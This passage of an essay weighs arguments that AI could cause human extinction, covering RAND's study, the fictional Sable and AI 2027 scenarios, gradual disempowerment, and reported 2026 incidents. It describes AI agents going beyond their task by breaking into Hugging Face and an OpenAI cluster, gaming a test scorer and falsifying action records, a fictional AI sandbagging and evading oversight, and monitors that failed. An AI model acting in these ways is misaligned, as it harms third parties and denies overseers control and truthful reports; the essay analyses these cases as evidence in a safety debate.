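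The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a superintelligence needn't limit itself to the three methods RAND had thought of. It also objected that conquerors rarely win by killing everybody. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. On this view, an AI could take control first and then take as long as it liked to kill everyone.

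The Rotterdam example is weaker than it looks. The German army had already been invading the Netherlands for four days, and the Dutch surrendered because they expected most people to live. People who thought an AI meant to kill them all would have no reason to surrender, though the AI could lie about its intentions. But the Observatory is right that control could come before killing. An AI that already ran the world's farms and factories could spend centuries looking for the isolated communities that RAND counted on. The hard part would then be gaining control, which the Observatory described only in outline, mentioning some hacking, hired help and propaganda. One reader complained that it should have given a concrete example.

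RAND's first requirement also leaves out the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, in which people die as a side effect of the AI pursuing other goals. Vermeer is probably right that none of his three methods could kill everyone by accident, but those methods don't include an AI filling the farmland with solar panels.

Experts on the same threat can disagree about whether anyone would survive it. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet concluded that nuclear war followed by famine could cause human extinction by 2100, and that malicious uses of AI, particularly to make biological weapons, could too, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported that the likelihood of both dangers remained low. The commission's AI scenario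 depends on a person with terrible intentions and doesn't require the AI to be misaligned.

### Sable

RAND assumed a hostile AI and asked what it could do. The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about how such an AI might come to exist. In it, a company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable and runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips to work on hard math problems. Galvanic is fairly careful, and has half a dozen tricks for training AIs not to escape, all tested on earlier models.

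While Sable works, it develops new ways of thinking. A trick meant to raise an alarm fails because it was designed for thoughts unlike the ones Sable now has. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention. It repeats the thoughts it wants to keep so that its next round of training will strengthen them. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and tamper with a smaller version of the model. Sable also builds a version that specializes in biomedicine. A pandemic comes in several waves, and everyone eventually dies.

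The story relies on some technical assumptions. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists them because a video version dropped several. In the book, Sable has long-term memory, reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words, and gets smarter the more chips it runs on at once. In the video, it reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. The video's makers wanted to show that a more capable version of today's technology might be enough for such a scenario.

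Changing details like this is a good way to find out which ones a story needs. But if Sable reasons in words, Galvanic can read at least some of its plans, so the video has to explain why nobody stops it. Replacing one mind on 200,000 chips with many ordinary copies also makes Sable's advantage less sudden, and Collier mainly criticized the book for relying on a sudden jump.

Barnett and colleagues complained that Yudkowsky and Soares promise to prove that everyone will die and then offer parables, including a whole part of the book about a fictional AI called Sable. Anyone who treats that story as evidence deserves the criticism. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, another page of their online supplement, that the story "isn't a prediction". They point out that each choice they made may look plausible on its own, but a few such choices together make the whole path very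 unlikely. Where they could, they gave Sable several options to show that none led to a good outcome.

This helps readers imagine alternatives, but it doesn't show that the alternatives would end the same way, because the same two people decided where each one led. The story also includes no estimate of how often a company with Galvanic's precautions would catch a model like Sable, and someone could write an equally plausible version in which the alarm goes off.

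### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project took a bigger risk in April 2025 by publishing *AI 2027*, a scenario with dates. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research in 2026. China steals one of its models in February 2027. By March the company has an AI that programs better than any human, and by September it has one that does AI research better than any human. The second system's goals are to succeed at its tasks and advance AI, and it treats its other instructions as annoying constraints. In October someone leaks evidence of this to the press, and a committee has to decide whether to continue.

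The forecasters wrote two endings. If the committee continues, everyone is dead by the end of 2030. If it slows down, the company brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives, although a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The second ending is the kind of survival story that Cappelen and colleagues want from skeptics, and it depends on a few people making the right decision in one month.

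titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, attacked the model behind the dates. It relies partly on a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task, by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete about half the time. This horizon has grown exponentially, doubling every few months. The forecasters gave substantial weight to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

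That small change has a very large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Then *n* doublings take

60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

which is always less than 60. However long the task, the AI will be able to do it within five years. The starting point hardly matters either. An AI that begins with a horizon of one hour reaches a month of work, about 167 hours, after 32 months. One that begins with a horizon of one second is 3,600 times worse, but it gets there after 52 months. If every doubling took six months, the first would need 44 months and the second 115. People who use the faster curve therefore learn surprisingly little about the future from measuring today's AI.

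titotal's criticism is a strong one, but it concerns the date. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for errors and had already published an improved model, although titotal thought most of his objections still applied. The response *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique, and its writer had already set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the forecasters' code. titotal objected most to people making major decisions about their lives on the basis of a poor model. Defenders asked which better model those people should use, since anyone choosing a career has to assume something about the next ten years.

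In February 2026 two of the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. They found that progress they could measure had gone at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario, and that most of their other predictions were on schedule. If progress continued at 65%, the superhuman researcher that the scenario places in September 2027 would arrive around the start of 2029. The forecasters were grading their own work, but their predictions were specific enough to check. So far the grades cover only how fast AI improves and how much companies spend on it. Even if every prediction for 2025 had been right, we still wouldn't know whether a superhuman researcher would turn against its makers.

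### A catastrophe with no takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, even if no AI ever plots against anyone. Ordinary people have some influence over companies and governments today because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments can take less notice of people, and any that keep relying on people may lose to competitors that don't. Companies that no longer depend on people can then lobby governments for rules that suit them, which weakens people's influence further.

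Kulveit and colleagues have to defend a different set of steps instead of explaining how an AI gets strange goals, hides them from its developers or defeats an army. AI has to become cheaper than people at nearly everything, including giving orders. Voters and owners have to lose control of institutions that still legally belong to them. This has to go on for years, in plain view, without anyone managing to reverse it. If AI systems mostly do what they are told, people could also ask them for warnings and for help in organizing a response.

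The longest gap in this scenario is between people losing influence and people dying. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) fills it with a flowchart in which widespread use of AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. That could kill a lot of people, but an economy run by AI would presumably be very rich, and feeding everyone would cost a tiny part of its output. People would starve only if they lost their savings, welfare payments and power to vote for more welfare, as well as their wages.

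Engines replaced working horses, and the number of horses in the United States fell from over 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Comparing humans to horses may be too gloomy, because horses couldn't vote or own the farms. Horses also didn't die out, because some people liked having them around.

Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose control. This is a real weakness, because a country whose workers can't buy food is likely to have riots, bankruptcies and fewer customers for whatever the AI produces. It might struggle to keep building the world's most complicated factories. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that AI might keep those factories running, but it would need a lot of independence by then.

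Gradual disempowerment is therefore a more believable way than Sable for humans to lose control, but a less believable way for everyone to die. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the result would be an existential catastrophe, which need not mean extinction.

### More detail, less probability

The scenarios deal with different steps of the standard argument, and none of them gives evidence for every step.

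| Step | RAND | Sable | AI 2027 | Gradual Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People build AI more capable than humans | assumed | assumed | forecast, with dates | assumed, but can be gradual |
| It pursues unintended goals | assumed | told as a story | told as a story | not needed |
| People fail to notice or correct this | listed as a requirement | told as a story | told as a story | people notice but can't coordinate |
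| It gains decisive power | partly examined | told as a story | told as a story | people hand it over |
| Everyone dies | examined closely | told as a story | told as a story | mostly left open |

Each detail added to fill a row makes the whole story less likely, but readers often find the story more convincing, much as Tversky and Kahneman's students did with the earthquake and the flood. A person who gives no details, though, seems to be avoiding the question, as Coxon found.

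Refuting one detail of a scenario doesn't settle much either. Doomers see each scenario as one of many possible routes to extinction, like one possible track for a hurricane. A forecaster who draws an exact track will almost certainly get it wrong, but she may still be right that the hurricane will hit Florida, since many other tracks may end there. Skeptics understandably find it maddening to spend weeks taking a scenario apart and then hear that it was only one of many.

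A refutation matters more when more extinction scenarios depend on the detail it refutes. If titotal is right about the growth curve, the dates in *AI 2027* lose their support, but the Sable scenario is unaffected. RAND's finding that people are scattered and adaptable affects every scenario in which an AI tries to kill everyone quickly. An AI's need for electricity and spare parts affects nearly every extinction scenario, so a skeptic gains more from studying robots and power stations than from finding mistakes in one scenario's plot.

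### The nanotechnology dispute

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario is an example of this dilemma. In a 2022 essay, he imagined a superintelligence that designs microscopic machines, which copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same time. He called them "diamondoid bacteria" and offered the scenario as a lower bound on what such an AI could do.

titotal is a computational physicist who works on simulations at that scale. For *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* he looked for the research behind the phrase and found none, since Yudkowsky had apparently coined it in 2021. But scientists had tried to build diamond-like structures a few atoms at a time. In the early 2000s a small group called the Nanofactory Collaboration drew up a plan with four stages. It hoped to finish three of them by 2023 and to have factories of this type on sale by 2030.

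The group's first problem was how to use a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then pull the tool away without them. A tool can't hold single atoms by friction, so it has to form a chemical bond with them and then break it. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a foundation and ripping your hand away. In an early simulation of one design, the tool failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five. A later paper claimed that a more advanced simulation worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

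Almost everyone in the group worked on theory. Its only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of the surface. The team would have needed good images to tell whether atoms had landed in the right place. It switched to silicon, which is easier to handle, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. titotal thinks the diamond research is now fairly dead, although he says it was honest science that someone may revive.

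Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that the diamond machines were only an example, and that a superintelligence might find a better material or a different technology. Living cells already copy themselves, so self-copying machines are possible. A critic in 1600 could have shown that no craftsman knew how to build a car, but he would have been wrong to conclude that nobody ever would. Some who worry about AI added that weaker AI systems would probably have pushed people aside before any AI needed such machines.

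These are good answers to anyone who thinks titotal refuted the whole danger, which he hadn't claimed to do. They are much weaker as a defense of a lower bound. Yudkowsky chose this example as something an AI could surely do, and nobody has shown that it can. An AI may well have other methods, but readers should now trust his estimate of its abilities less and ask for another example before relying on it.

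The Nottingham team's experience also supports Pinker's point that even a very intelligent system would have to experiment. The theorists' calculations may have been fine, but they didn't show how slow it is to repair a blunt tip when you are working on diamond.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) suggests a way to make this argument more productive. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, says people have thought hard about how capable AI may become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It wants researchers to choose one technology, state their assumptions about the AI (how many copies there are, how fast they work, what equipment they have) and estimate how long the technology would take to build. Epoch knew of only one public example, a study by Damon Binder, which found that an economy with plenty of robots could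 double its solar power within weeks.

Such estimates are sometimes right decades in advance. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach space, and that one burning gunpowder couldn't. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch admits that it chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse.

Epoch's method also partly answers the objection that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs with the skills of top human experts could build the machines within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but doomers would then need to argue that greater intelligence could make the difference.

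### Details that nobody should publish

Leaving out the details is also safer, because the most convincing scenario would be a complete set of instructions for killing everyone, and somebody might follow them. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) says that skeptics can reasonably ask for a detailed argument, but that people are naturally and wisely reluctant to develop or share such instructions.

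He lists two further obstacles. If humans can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence, so the description can't show what is special about a superintelligence. And a strong warning tends to make people act, which prevents the disaster. Programmers spent years fixing old software before the year 2000, and afterward many people decided the danger had been exaggerated.

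The danger of publishing is a good reason to keep some details secret, but someone who has no detailed scenario can use it as an excuse. The public can't tell which is the case, though people who are shown the details in private sometimes can. When Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might work, he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in 1939 he asked other physicists to hold back their measurements. He and Einstein still took detailed claims about uranium to President Roosevelt. Someone with a dangerous scenario today could show it to government scientists with the right clearance and let them report whether it holds up.

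Secrecy is also necessary for only part of the argument. Publishing the technical details of a weapon is dangerous, but explaining why training would produce a hostile AI, or why its developers wouldn't notice, would help a terrorist very little. Those are the steps that Pinker and Amodei dispute, and doomers can discuss them fully in public.

### What a scenario can establish

A careful scenario can show that something is possible, or at least that nobody has ruled it out. Vermeer's team expected people to be too hard to wipe out, but found one threat it couldn't exclude and another that might refute its hypothesis. Those findings should sway someone who thought extinction was physically absurd, but they shouldn't much change the view of someone who already thought it possible and wanted to know whether it was likely.

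Scenarios also help identify what an AI still lacks. Axios reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would need to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. RAND also lists the ability to keep running without human maintenance, which depends more on robots than on language models. People can test for some of these abilities. They can also watch for human actions, such as giving AI a part in launching nuclear weapons or running a factory without staff.

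A warning sign is only useful if somebody chooses it beforehand. Otherwise doomers will see one in every strange thing a model does, and skeptics will explain each one away. This makes the dated steps in *AI 2027* valuable, even though the dates are probably wrong. Readers can check whether AI is speeding up AI research, which happens in the scenario long before the ending.

Spelling out an extinction scenario doesn't establish how probable it is. Weather forecasters can run a model of a storm many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs reach Florida. They trust the count because they know the physics and have compared earlier forecasts with thousands of real storms. Nobody can do that with superintelligence, so if someone wrote a thousand stories like Sable's and 900 ended in extinction, the count would only reflect what the writer expects.

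## Which steps of the argument have been observed in AI systems

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, broke into a company that had nothing to do with the test they were taking. Some doomers see this as the beginning of what they predicted, while some skeptics blame bad engineering. Both camps can now argue about at least the first three steps of the standard argument using real systems rather than fictional ones like Sable.

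### Step one: AI more capable than humans

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence on the first step is about how fast AI is improving.

Some of that evidence is easy to check. In July 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup *AI #178*. The conjecture is about sets of polynomial formulas that move points in space. It says that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the formulas never send two points to the same place. Fable found formulas with a determinant of −2 everywhere that send three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can put the three points into the formulas and confirm this without trusting Anthropic.

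Other claims are harder to check. In November the same mathematician, Levent Alpöge, said he believed he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that nobody had verified the proof, but that Meta's head of AI had already responded by announcing that "superintelligence is arriving". AI performance is also still uneven. In the month of Fable's discovery, an OpenAI employee said that GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files through what he called an honest mistake.

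AI models' scores on METR's time horizon, the measure behind the dates in *AI 2027*, are close to the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably test. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

On November 5, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reported that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. No other measurement alarmed people as much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, which an Anthropic founder called proprietary. METR also measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, which don't capture the work of deciding what to test, a large part of research. A skeptic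 complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence, though she also thinks that some of the existing evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year.

AI research can speed up without the speedup sustaining itself. Suppose each generation of AI makes research *f* times faster, but the next generation takes *h* times as much work. Each generation then takes *h/f* times as long to build as the one before. If research gets 50% faster each time and the work grows by 30%, the wait shrinks by 13% per generation and progress keeps accelerating. If the work grows by 80%, the wait gets 20% longer each time, even though AI is doing more of the research than ever. METR's result suggests that the wait has been shrinking at Anthropic, but one comparison with earlier years isn't enough to establish whether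 it will keep shrinking. The newsletter Big Technology rightly calls self-improving AI a research goal rather than an inevitability.

### What the agents did in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a string of text called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

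Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck had found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

OpenAI gave three outside investigators access, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These agents ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained full administrator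 access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The investigators found that agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer never made that check, so this effort didn't improve their scores. The first press reports, such as one by Fortune (2026), had said instead that the models were looking for answers to the test.

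### Step two: goals that people did not intend

The investigators inferred the agents' motives from their chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works. These notes are unusually direct evidence because agents wrote in them that attacking another company was probably outside their task, then did it anyway. One agent hesitated until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitating agent treated that post as permission.

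Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. This resembles instrumental convergence but isn't quite what the theory predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares's coffee robot protects itself so that it can finish its task, while several of these agents volunteered for experiments that ruined their own chances of passing. Their behavior should still worry anyone who hopes that rival AI systems will keep one another in check.

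Other agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", and another destroyed some of the group's work to stop a transfer of private data.

OpenAI thinks its training contributed to the behavior. During one training run, the model increasingly probed the limits of its test environment to cheat, and the training rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI had also given its agents a hacking test, reduced their safeguards and offered them no good way to give up. The incident is good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended. It is much weaker evidence for the second step as doomers usually mean it, because these agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they had any goal that would persist after it.

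There have been other incidents like the one in July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company blamed "recklessness, or a willingness to take harmful actions" in the narrow pursuit of a task. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents that METR had documented across all the major AI companies. In September, Forlini (2026) reported on another batch in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In a lawsuit that OpenAI disputes, California alleges that the company has admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole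 a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

Impossible tasks seem to be a common trigger for misbehavior by AI agents. In October a research company called Trajectory Labs asked agents for the answers to math problems that didn't exist and told them never to stop. About 40 agents probed the real website of Epoch AI, and some impersonated its staff, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account. Trajectory Labs said it had used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

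### Step three: people fail to notice or correct it

OpenAI failed to recognize the problem for weeks. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, and one of the company's teams saw agents using the message board and the internet later that month. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't realize what the messages meant. Their repairs incidentally wiped the board, but agents had built a new one by July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

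The agents went unnoticed even though they didn't try very hard to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified records of an agent's actions, but these were small trials, and the falsification was meant to deceive the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

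Skeptics can point out that the agents had written down their plans, and that OpenAI had tools for reading such notes but hadn't switched them on for this test. The company says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well they would have done, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. Doomers can answer that an AI that did try to hide its plans would be harder to catch, and that a company in a hurry will leave some safeguard switched off.

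Once people knew about the agents, they stopped them without much trouble. After Hugging Face cut off access, one agent interpreted the error message as a sign of maintenance or heavy traffic and waited. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release, after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests caught the problem, but their result also means that OpenAI hadn't fixed the behavior two months after the July incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

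The investigation was also limited. OpenAI chose the dates, and the seven questions it agreed on with the investigators didn't cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't question the main model. They also had more text than they could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI, mostly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* picked out a footnote about the malicious code with the misleading description. The AI reviewer hadn't made clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI reviewer suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem. The investigators found no sign that either did so on purpose, but if people have to rely on AI to investigate AI, even unintentional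 bias makes the third step more plausible.

### Steps four and five: decisive power and extinction

Nobody has shown that an AI system can take or hold decisive power. The closest case so far is the agents' control of an OpenAI research cluster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this a "significant loss of control" in a Hindustan Times article of that title. The article cites a United Nations panel's definition, under which people lose control when they can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI arguably lost control in this sense for some days in July, but the agents didn't have decisive power, because OpenAI was able to regain control.

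Several informed people forecast much worse soon, though nobody has yet observed what they describe. Amodei wrote in September that in 6–12 months a swarm like this one, but more capable, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of AI taking control within three years, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

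Ordinary outages can be mistaken for such a takeover. After outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, the Secretary of Homeland Security said a technology contact thought superintelligence might be responsible, though the Secretary himself was 98% sure they weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that the causes were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

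An AI that controls computers would also need a way to act on the physical world. Talking Points Memo observed that the extinction stories depend on connections between data centers and the real world that may not exist. It suggested worrying about an AI that takes over the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locks everyone out, a catastrophe that nearly everyone would survive.

Nobody can observe the fifth step in advance, so evidence about it has to be indirect, such as RAND's study of what it would take to kill everyone.

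### How developers rate the danger

Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as low, while OpenAI wrote that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities. These assessments aren't comparable, because Anthropic's is about how likely harm is and OpenAI's is about what its models could do. A low rating for one model is also weak evidence about the risk from superintelligence. Hubinger, for example, calls the risk from present models low but still fears extinction within ten years.

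Outsiders can check these ratings only as far as the companies let them. Anthropic has said that it is giving six METR staff access like that of employees, but Mother Jones judged the arrangement less independent than bank examination. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing. Wijk and colleagues admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting future investigators had affected some of their decisions while drafting their report, but they stand by their conclusions. Their frankness makes them easier to trust, but a company's rating would be more credible if the people checking it didn't need the company's permission.

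### One incident, two explanations

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's main problem was its models rather than its security. He called the models severely misaligned in "exactly" the way that people on the forum LessWrong had long feared. They work to finish tasks even by means that their users have tried to block. He expects this to get worse by default as models improve, and expects the models to start hiding it. He thinks it could kill everyone in the long run.

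The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, offered another explanation in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*. He thinks models cheat and are overconfident because companies train them to score well on crude measures, such as how many tasks they complete. He compared AI to a car with a fine engine but steering and brakes that don't work, rather than the supercar most people imagine, which wants to take the wheel from its driver. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better.

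Both men blame training that rewards the wrong things, but they disagree about whether anyone knows how to fix it. Acemoglu recommends simpler measures and narrower uses. ExploitGym was already narrow, and its actual measure was about as simple as possible. If the agents had known that, they could have handed in their flags at once without breaking into Hugging Face, but they would still have cheated. A simpler measure might therefore have prevented the break-in without making the agents more honest.

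OpenAI found that the model was over 100 times less likely to break into systems during this test when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. That supports Acemoglu's view that ordinary precautions work. But if precautions cut the rate of bad runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a company that runs a million agents will still have about 100 bad ones. A repair can also cause new problems. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects that this came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

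Both explanations use words like "want", which some skeptics reject. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without volition. That position is sensible, but a lack of volition would reduce the danger less than it may seem to, because the standard argument only requires an AI that reliably works toward a bad result.

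### What each view forbids

An observation supports a view only if the opposite observation would have counted against it. Suppose a woman puts P(doom) at 10%. She thinks that an incident like July's had a 90% chance of happening by the end of 2026 if AI is going to cause extinction, and a 50% chance if it isn't. Her estimate should now rise to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 17%

But if 2026 had passed without such an incident, her estimate should have fallen to about 2%. If she would have stayed at 10% in that case, because dangerous systems might be hiding, she can't consistently raise it now that one has occurred.

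Doomers predicted this kind of behavior in outline, having warned for years that AI would cheat, gather resources and deceive. One reader of the METR report wrote on LessWrong that the long-ago predictions had come true, but conceded that he hadn't foreseen details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their chances. Many doomers also tell stories in which a misaligned AI behaves perfectly until it is sure of winning. The July agents were weak and misbehaved anyway, in notes that anyone at OpenAI with access could have read. That is some evidence against those stories, or at least evidence that people will get warnings first. If Mowshowitz is right that later models will hide more, fewer incidents could mean either that companies have solved the problem or that models have learned to conceal it. Doomers should decide now what evidence would convince them that companies had solved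 it.

Skeptics have the same duty. Ng was reassured that GPT-4 wouldn't start a pretend nuclear war, so he should be somewhat alarmed that a later model attacked a real company. The evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. They expected an AI that badly misunderstood its purpose to fail at small jobs before anyone gave it large ones, and the July agents failed in a test. But they also counted on people to monitor AI systems and limit their access, which OpenAI didn't do well enough.

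Marcus (2026) predicts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI won't cause extinction by 2030. He will probably be right, but many doomers probably expect the same. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance over ten years, which would fit Hubinger's "more than 10%", would still expect people to survive until 2030. Christiano's claim of "high risk" within three years is also hard to test, because it could be right even if nothing happened. Acemoglu's view is easier to test. It implies that break-ins like July's should become rare, even as models improve, if companies reward models for admitting that a task is impossible, as OpenAI has begun to do, and monitor them properly. If break-ins don't become rare despite these measures, he should change his mind.

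The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues has the best record of what people said in advance would change their minds about AI risk. One question was whether testers would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The July agents acquired resources, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe any agent copying its model to outside computers or resisting shutdown, so the question remains open, with more than three years left.

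| Step | Observed by late 2026 | Not observed |
|---|---|---|
| People build AI more capable than humans | rapid gains; an original result in mathematics; faster AI research at Anthropic with AI's help | superintelligence; proof that the acceleration sustains itself |
| It pursues unintended goals | agents that cheated and attacked outside companies during tests | a harmful goal that outlasts the task |
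| People fail to notice or correct this | weeks of missed warnings at OpenAI | a misaligned system that people found but couldn't stop |
| It gains decisive power | temporary control of some computers | power that people couldn't take back |
| Everyone dies | nothing | cannot be observed in advance |

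## Who must prove what before AI development goes ahead

People often take precautions against dangers they think unlikely. Radiologists generally recommend a biopsy when they see more than about a 2% chance of breast cancer. They wouldn't tell a woman she has cancer on that evidence, and no surgeon would remove the breast. A biopsy requires little proof because it does little harm compared with missing a tumor. Similarly, someone who thinks Coxon is probably wrong can still support testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but would need much stronger evidence to support banning them.

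### Weighing a precaution against its cost

The simplest rule for such decisions is to take a precaution if it saves more, on average, than it costs:

p × s × L > C

Here p is the chance of a disaster, s is the share of such disasters that the precaution would prevent, L is the loss, and C is the cost of the precaution. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand used a version of this rule in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard.

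Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. Two more weeks of testing would cost $40 million and have a 50% chance of catching the problem. On average, testing would save 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $50 million, so the company should test even though the model would probably have done no harm. If the chance of damage were below 0.8%, testing would cost more than it saved on average.

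The rule works much less well for extinction. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million. At $10 million each, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $80 billion, and removing a 10% chance would be worth $8 quadrillion, or about 70 years of the world's output. Nobody could pay that, so a price that people accept for slightly safer roads clearly doesn't apply to extinction. The figures also leave out future generations, whom some philosophers count.

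When the possible loss is this large, the rule justifies almost any precaution against almost any hypothetical threat. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes this objection and adds that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. The rule can also justify opposite actions. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that only advanced AI could stop some future plague from killing everyone, the same arithmetic favors faster development. The answer then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can measure either.

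This argument is a good reason not to reorganize the world around a one-in-a-million risk, but it is a poor reply to Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10%. A 10% chance of death is worth taking seriously even if L is not astronomical, so anyone who disagrees with him has to address whether his probability is right.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

People have had to decide once before whether to go ahead with something that might kill everyone. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. There, Edward Teller suggested that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse.

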